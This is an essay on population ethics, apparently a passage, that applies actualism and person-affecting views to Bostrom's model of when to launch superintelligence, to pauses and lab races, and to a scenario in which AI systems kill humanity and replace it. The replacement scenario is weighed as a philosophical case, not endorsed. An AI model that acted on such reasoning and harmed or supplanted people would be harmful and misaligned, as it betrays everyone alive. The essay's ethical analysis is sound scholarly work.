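Roberts objects to any such exchange rate. She asks whether someone who let a two-year-old's well-being fall from 10 to zero could make up for it by having twenty more children, or thirty or forty, and she concludes that numbers are irrelevant. Her question is a good one, but the example involves neglecting a child, which we might condemn because the child has a right to our care. If everyone alive would lose 2 units of well-being out of 10 so that humanity could continue, it is much harder to believe that the number of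 lives at stake makes no difference.

McMahan sees a dilemma for his own position. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, our reasons to avoid extinction and to create a better-off person instead of a less well-off one are both weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. There are so many possible future people that even weak reasons to create each of them could add up to a strong reason to avoid extinction, which addresses part of the first problem. Chappell answers the second by comparing procreation to organ donation. A person may keep both kidneys without denying that a dialysis patient's life is valuable, and the right to refuse a pregnancy is at least as strong.

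That answer leaves a gap, because if each person may decline to have children, everyone may decline, and humanity could die out without anyone having done wrong. The hybrid view can explain why it would be wrong for a government to sterilize its citizens, or for existing people to agree to end humanity for a small benefit. It has more difficulty explaining what would be wrong if the members of a last generation each just preferred not to have children.

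McMahan also admits that his view may have a harsh implication about lives that contain both good and bad. Suppose that a noncomparative harm counts three times as much as an equal benefit. A life containing 20 units of good and 10 of bad is worth living, but the reason against creating it outweighs the reason in favour by 30 to 20. Creating enough such people could be worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living. Philosophers call this a Sadistic Conclusion, though McMahan thinks there are arguments that his view doesn't entail it. If it does, the prospect of a long future of mediocre lives would be a reason for extinction.

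Giving created happiness less weight does not prevent extreme demands either. In a risky version of Thornley's sacrifice, the present generation's losses would only slightly raise the chance of the Good Future. A total utilitarian must accept the sacrifice if it raises that chance by about one in twelve million. (Thornley gives eight in ten million, but that is ten times what his figures imply.) If created happiness had half the usual weight, the threshold would rise only to about one in six million. Roberts considers it fanatical to accept such losses for a tiny chance of survival. Anyone who counts future lives in proportion to their number and probability will have to explain at what point such sacrifices are no longer required.

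### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley thinks person-affecting views don't really avoid such problems. His argument uses Derek Parfit's thought experiments about people who divide. Surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would share her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in both.

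| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't split Anna | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Split Anna | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the surgeons don't split her. A person-affecting theorist must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them. If both are extra, only Anna's 80 and 70 matter, and hard views forbid the split. But splitting seems better for Anna. If only Lefty's half of the brain survived, Anna would in effect have a further 100 units of good life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival as well could make that a misfortune. So a theorist who holds a hard view and treats both as extra forbids something that is better for the one person who exists anyway and very good for everyone else, which a person-affecting view is not supposed to do.

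Lefty's and Righty's situations are the same, so it would be arbitrary to treat only one of them as extra. A compromise is to give each half weight. Thornley tests this by changing the figures. Without a split, Anna again has 80. In one version of the split, she has 10, Lefty has 90 and Righty has 10. This seems better for her than not splitting, because 10 followed by Lefty's 90 would be better than 80, and adding Righty does no harm. In another version, Anna has 10 and Lefty and Righty have 60 each, which is better still because the total is higher and the shares are more equal. But with half weights, that version scores only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so the theorist has to prefer Anna's 80.

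The remaining possibility is to count Lefty and Righty in full. That gives the right result for Anna, but it brings back the demands that made total utilitarianism unattractive. Thornley imagines humans who reproduce rather like amoebae, with each person splitting in two after 70 years. One of the two soon dies, while the other lives for 70 more years and splits again. A person-affecting theory that counts all these successors in full and adds up expected well-being would require the present generation to give up nearly everything good in their own lives for a tiny chance that the series continues for a billion years. Thornley finds this about as implausible as the original sacrifice.

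A defender of person-affecting views can reply that the amoeba people make the sacrifice for their own futures, while ordinary people would be making it for strangers who might never exist. Thornley answers that this makes little difference to him, because he is troubled by the enormous sacrifice and its tiny chance of success. He admits that he has no further argument. I think the reply is stronger than he allows, because accepting a sacrifice that will probably fail is different when it is for one's own sake than when one is required to accept it for someone else's.

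If the dilemma succeeds, it removes a reason for preferring person-affecting views, but it doesn't directly show that extinction is wrong. Thornley says there are many other ways to resist the argument that small reductions in extinction risk matter more than saving lives today.

### What existing people can object to

Someone who gives merely possible people no weight can still oppose most of the ways humanity might end. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. She accepts only the last two because she is a contractualist. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may reject a principle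 only because of its implications for individuals.

An actualist can accept both of her objections too. Early deaths made the war in the earlier example wrong, and people who learned that they were the last generation might despair or lose interest in projects that depend on successors. But these objections are weakest when extinction is gradual and painless. In the case of the pill, distress would have to reduce each existing person's welfare by more than 2 units to make taking it worse for them. Much of that distress might come from the belief that losing all later generations is a tragedy. If the actualist is right, that belief is mistaken, and persuading people of this would be one way to remove the objection.

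Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists can take the interests of merely possible people into account. Finneron-Burns holds that we wrong people only by failing to take their interests into account, and that nobody bears a burden by never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Following Parfit's last paper, they say that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. If we don't create her, we don't burden her, but we fail to do something that would have been good for her, and she might reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

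Finneron-Burns also argues that existence isn't an interest, since only someone who exists can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that what matters is the kind of life a person would have, because otherwise we couldn't explain why a miserable person has a complaint about having been created. Finneron-Burns's remaining worry is that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, because almost everything prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to existence might weigh less than the claims of people who exist anyway.

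How much less claims to existence count is crucial for contractualists, who usually compare objections one person at a time, without adding them together. With the pill, a future person could object to missing 10 units and an existing person could object to missing 2. If claims to existence have half the usual weight, the future person's objection is stronger by 5 to 2. If they have a tenth, it is weaker by 1 to 2, however many future people there are. A tiny weight can be enough on a view like Chappell's, which adds lives together, but a contractualist must give claims to existence more than a fifth of the usual weight for the future person's objection to be stronger.

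Beard and Kaczmarek argue only that contractualism doesn't require anyone to deny that possible people have claims. They regard that denial as a legitimate contractualist position, comparable to presentism or actualism among consequentialists. They have argued elsewhere that extinction would also wrong past people, by squandering the sacrifices those people made for posterity. An actualist can count past people, since their existence doesn't depend on what we do now. But Beard and Kaczmarek don't think that squandering those sacrifices makes past people worse off, so this wrong wouldn't appear in a total of well-being.

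### A role that nobody fills

Hare offers a different way to take account of people who never exist. He suggests that what matters is sometimes how things would have gone for whoever would have been in a person's position, even if that is somebody else. His example is a safety officer, Tess, whose decisions affect who has accidents as well as how badly they are hurt. Most of last year's accident victims would have had no accident if she had acted differently, so she didn't benefit them as individuals. She still did her job well, because the victims as a group were healthier than those who would otherwise have had accidents.

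Thornley classifies Hare's proposal as a wide form of actualism. On wide views, we first match each person with herself across the available outcomes, and then match some of the remaining people with one another, usually as many as possible. In the choice between Joy and Lesserjoy, for example, we match the two and ought to create Joy.

This is an improvement when people are choosing between different sets of successors. On the earlier figures, a generation that plundered the planet would leave its successors with −1 each, whereas whoever filled the same place after preservation would have had 10. The successors could object to that difference even if none of them would have existed on a preserved planet.

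Nobody is in that position if people take the infertility pill. Existing people match themselves, and the future people who would have had a well-being of 10 each have no counterparts among those who exist if the pill is taken. Matching also makes little difference when the future population would be very small. Suppose the pill failed for a few couples, whose ten children had a well-being of 11 each, while refusing it would have led to billions of people with 10 each. The ten children would match only ten of those billions and would be better off than they were, and the rest would again count for nothing.

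## What actualism says about speeding up or pausing AI

The choice about the ageing treatment closely resembles one Bostrom considers about AI. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing but might also kill everyone, and asks when people should launch it. He counts only people alive today, so his calculation is presentist. An actualist must also count everyone who will in fact be born.

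### Bostrom's sums for existing people

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

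(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This tolerance for risk comes mainly from the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk. He warns that the best timeline, all things considered, also depends on important factors he leaves out. In the comments on the version he posted to the forum LessWrong, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

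People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the basic timing model, one existing person in 40 dies each year before the launch. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that existing people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%, but if it halves every year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%.

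Some well-informed people think the risk is very high. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is far below 97%, so on Bostrom's figures launching is much better for existing people than never launching. But if the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years before launching is even better for them. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best. Someone who cares only about existing people can therefore support a long pause, provided that safety research would lower the risk fast enough.

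Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help. He assumes very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios it is best to pause for a few months or years after reaching AGI, before deploying it widely. It can even make sense to speed up the work before AGI to reach the rapid gains sooner.

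### Adding the people who come later

If people launch and everyone dies, the actualist counts the same people as Bostrom does. At a 50% risk of extinction, launching offered each of them an expected 700 more years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. An actualist who judges the launch by its prospects agrees with Bostrom's calculation.

The calculation changes if people never launch and humanity survives, because later generations are then actual people too. Suppose each later person lives for 80 years and none of them would have existed after a launch. Never launching is then better for actual people if there are more than 8.25 later people for each person alive today, or about 66 billion in all. In that case, actualism implies that launching would have been wrong.

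One LessWrong commenter objected that, by Bostrom's analysis, any previous generation should have gambled everything on a very slim chance of immortality. An actualist can reply that our ancestors were right to refuse such gambles, because we exist and our interests count. But if our ancestors had gambled and died out, an actualist would have to judge the gamble by their interests alone.

If a launch succeeds, the people born afterwards count in its favour. Under either rule A or rule B, an actualist who launches can then accept more risk than Bostrom's calculations allow. If success led to nine further lives of 1,400 years for each existing person, and never launching would have led to different people, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 97% to 99.7%.

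The same thing happens when people choose how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, births replace deaths until the launch, and nobody is born after it. The next table gives the total expected years of life for everyone on the actualist's list, divided by the number of people alive today. The assumption about births is an addition to Bostrom's basic model, which the other figures follow.

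| | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people launch now | 700 | 910 | 429 |
| If people wait 9.4 years | 700 | 1,149 | 541 |
| If people wait 50 years | 700 | 1,149 | 1,446 |

Actualism implies that if we launch now, we act wrongly, because existing people would have done better if we had waited 9.4 years. If we instead wait 9.4 or fifty years, we act rightly. The fifty-year wait is bad for people alive today, most of whom would die before the launch, but the benefits to people born in the meantime outweigh this loss.

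The verdict against launching now assumes that nobody is born after a launch. Suppose instead that a successful launch would lead to new people who would not have existed after either wait. If there were more than three of them for every ten existing people, each with 1,400 years of life, launching now would also be right for those who did it.

Another commenter worried that people who reapplied Bostrom's model every year would postpone the launch forever. This can't happen in the basic model, because the level of risk at which people should launch is the same every year. Children born during the wait don't change that level, since everyone has the same death rate whatever their age. If death rates realistically depended on age, the young would lose less by waiting, and the difficulty from the ageing example would return.

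### When somebody else can launch

The argument so far assumes that humanity acts as a single decision-maker, but as Bostrom says, nobody has full control over when AGI arrives. A laboratory that holds back may only let a rival go first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer with a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is closer to an assumption than a finding, because the model is set up so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

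Suppose that a leader could launch now at a 50% risk or spend a year on safety work and launch at 45%. If it gives up, a rival will launch in a year at 50%. With Bostrom's death rates and these invented risks, existing people can expect the following:

| Leader's choice | Years for each existing person |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 |
| Do safety work for a year, then launch | 752 |
| Give up and let the rival launch | 684 |

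The leader's options don't include the 910 years from a longer wait, because the leader can't bring that wait about alone. An actualist can criticize the leader for wasting its year, but not for failing to wait nine years. Giving up wouldn't protect later generations either, since humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving whether the leader launched now or the rival launched later.

This makes the leader's position quite different from that of a generation with the infertility pill. The leader mostly affects the size of the risk and which later people exist, and has much less influence over whether any exist. But if many people would be born after a successful launch, each of the three choices could still be right for a leader who made it, because each would lead to different people being born.

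Governments that could agree on a long pause would be closer to deciding the matter for humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, although it may be hard to check whether they comply. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military programmes, or enforcement might require oppressive controls. Better chips and algorithms might also accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in capability when it ended. These outcomes would be bad for both existing and later people, so the argument about who counts hardly affects these concerns.

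He also fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Here it does matter who counts. A permanent ban would deprive existing people of their chance of very long lives. But if humanity adopted one and survived for long enough, strong actualism would imply that adopting it was right. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. On actualism, that could be true if people launched superintelligence and false if they never did.

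In early December 2026 no general pause was in force, but some people with influence over the leading companies wanted a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

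### What existing people want for posterity

Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers their concern for others, but only for people who are already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and the grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Several LessWrong commenters objected that people also want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside. For an actualist it belongs here too, because the existing people who want humanity to continue are actual even if everyone dies. If a person's life goes worse when that wish fails, extinction does her a harm that Bostrom's calculations don't include.

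Suppose each existing person values humanity's survival as much as w extra years of her own life, and that humanity would certainly survive if nobody launched. Launching is then better for existing people when

(1 − x) × (1,400 + w) > 40 + w.

Someone who would give up all 40 of her remaining years for humanity's survival has a w of 40. That seems a strong concern for posterity, but it lowers the limit only from 97% to 94%. To lower it to 50%, she would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,320 years of her own life. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to her life, a w of 40 would lower the limit from 33% to 20%. Concern for posterity matters more when existing people have little to gain, as with the infertility pill.

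The commenters disagreed about how strong the wish is. One doubted that people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, the small part that posterity plays in political debate, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues whose participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. Another pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone could live happily until they died. This scenario is very close to the infertility pill, and horror at it would be evidence of a real concern for posterity, though it wouldn't show how much people would sacrifice for it.

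Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly considers how good people's lives would feel and neglects what they want. Häggström cares about future generations, for example, and Bostrom's calculations leave that preference out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables for a chance to live to 1,000, and suspects they would reject even a 1% risk. Diminishing returns could explain part of this, since people may value the thousandth year of life less than the next one. Bostrom tests a moderate version of diminishing returns. It lengthens the optimal wait before launch from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, later years are discounted at 3%, and life after launch is twice as good as now.

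An actualist who thinks that only experiences affect well-being can't use this defence of posterity, because if everyone died suddenly, nobody would be left to feel disappointed. Actualism is a view about whose interests count and leaves open what those interests are, so an actualist can accept or reject this account of well-being. Even where existing people's wishes do count, they give a reason to preserve humanity only as far as existing people care about later generations.

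### AI successors as actual people

In the infertility pill case, nobody comes after the last generation, but AI systems might remain after an AI catastrophe. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, contrasts AI with an asteroid that destroys all complex life, because AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilization and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, but it would leave open the chance of an enormous future population of AIs.

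If those AIs had good or bad lives, they would count as actual people for an actualist. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing people would each have 40 units of welfare without a launch but 0 if AI killed them. For each existing person, the AI successors would have 100 units in total, and the later humans they replaced would have had 1,000.

| | Launch, and AIs replace humans | Don't launch |
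|---|---|---|
| If people launch | 100 | 40 |
| If people don't launch | 0 | 1,040 |

Under actualism, if people launch, the AIs count and the later humans don't. Launching is then obligatory, because it scores 100 and not launching scores 40. If people don't launch, the later humans count and the AIs don't. Not launching is then obligatory, because it scores 1,040 and launching scores 0. A total utilitarian would count everyone in both cases, compare 100 with 1,040, and forbid the launch whatever people did.

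This goes further than the permission to take the pill, which benefited the people who took it. Here everyone alive dies for no benefit to themselves, and the launch is still right because it creates enough new beings with good lives, even though the human future would have been ten times better. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* lists a growing number of philosophers who accept that we may create someone with a barely good life instead of someone else with a wonderful one. But perhaps few of them would also accept that we may kill everyone alive in the process.

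An actualist can resist this case, which depends on adding up well-being across people whose interests conflict. Perspectival Pareto alone doesn't settle it. An actualist who recognizes rights can say that nobody may kill eight billion people to make room for others. She could also give extra weight to the well-being of people already alive. If it counted three times as much, the launch would come out worse, 120 to 100. But this weighting would protect existing people only if the AI population were fairly small, and AI systems may be easy to copy.

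The verdict also depends on whether the AIs have any well-being. If they don't, only existing people count after the launch, and launching was wrong because it scores 0 against 40 for not launching. If the AIs' lives are miserable, launching was even worse. Some critics of Barnett's position expect a world of advanced machines with nobody to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this rests on a confusion, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he hopes that AIs and humans can live together as moral peers. Treating AIs as moral peers doesn't require us to let them replace us, just as recognizing foreigners as our equals doesn't require us to let them invade. Strong actualism justifies the replacement only because it lets the beings created by a choice count in favour of that choice.

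*Why I am not a successionist* opposes replacement on different grounds. It grants that a definition of value that included only biological humans would be hard to justify, and appeals instead to a preference for one's own kind. People wouldn't agree to the killing of their families so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. An actualist can count this preference among the interests of existing people. It doesn't conflict with her theory, unlike a belief that extinction is a tragedy for those who never exist. But a large enough number of contented AIs could outweigh it in her total.

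### Disputes about risk and disputes about who counts

Barnett's main reason for speeding up AI is its benefit to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He focuses on present people because he thinks we can't predict how a policy will affect the world over billions of years, and he doesn't claim that future people have no moral importance. He observes that nobody defends a housing policy or a war by its effects over that span. He also argues that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be powerful enough to cure ageing, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also take that benefit seriously.

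Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one percentage point. He estimates that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during those ten years, although Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million.

Bostrom's model supports both of Barnett's judgments. If the risk starts at 50%, launching now gives existing people 700 years each. Waiting a year to cut the risk by ten percentage points gives them 820, while waiting ten years to cut it by one point gives them only 565. A total utilitarian would probably accept the ten-year delay, since one percentage point could be worth an enormous number of later lives. The actualist's answer again depends on what people do. If they launch now and nobody is born afterwards, launching was right, because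 it gives 700 years rather than 565. If they wait ten years and births replace deaths, waiting was right, because the total for everyone born before the launch is 724, compared with 700 for launching now.

Most of the practical disagreement, however, is about the size of the risk and what a delay would achieve. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected the faults they found. That is good evidence about technologies whose failures leave survivors to learn from them, but much weaker evidence about one whose first bad failure might kill everyone. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Someone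 who accepted his estimate could reject Barnett's conclusion without giving merely possible people any weight.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about similar questions. They disagreed most about whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil thought the chance was about 20%, and Kokotajlo thought it was above 50%. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once AIs were far more numerous and capable. Neither disagreement depends on a theory of population ethics.

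A pause can also increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each new step in capability from the danger of living with existing systems. A pause stops the new steps but prolongs exposure to existing systems. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause and developers then resume the same path, the pause only adds exposure. If research reduces the exposure rate by about 10% a month, a 12-month pause adds as much exposure as seven months at the original rate, but it also makes later development safer. Whether existing people have good reason to support a pause of a given length can therefore depend on what safety research achieves during it.

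Some LessWrong critics thought Bostrom had left out important possibilities. One pointed out that he estimates safety progress in great detail but never asks how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. Another critic was more worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else for ever. An actualist would count the suffering of people who lived under such a regime in full, because those people would be actual.

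Häggström raises the separate question of who should decide. He thinks developers need informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. An actualist can support requiring consent, because the people who would give or refuse it already exist. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on LessWrong that a patient who decides whether to have surgery can still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

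Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an easy way to deflect objections to the reckless policy his paper seems to favour. Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from a person-affecting view. The accusation is a little unfair, because Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also calls surgery for a fatal condition the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if later generations don't count. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in this careless way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

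One LessWrong critic attacked the idea of counting only existing people and compared it to a sociopath's outlook. Others replied that giving equal weight to billions of strangers is not selfish. Bostrom added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That seems true, but as his critic answered, giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

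Another commenter isolated the issue better. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97%, if the survivors have 1,400 years each. Either way, existing people can expect an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. The commenter found the certain killing horrible and the gamble even worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that his simplest model leaves out many relevant factors, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

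Strong actualism can also imply that the gamble is worse, but only in some circumstances. If people chose the certain killing, the survivors' descendants would exist and count in its favour. If they chose the gamble and everyone died, only the people already alive at the time of the choice would count, and the two options would have been equally good for them. They would have had no reason to prefer the option that left somebody alive, unless they had wanted humanity to continue.
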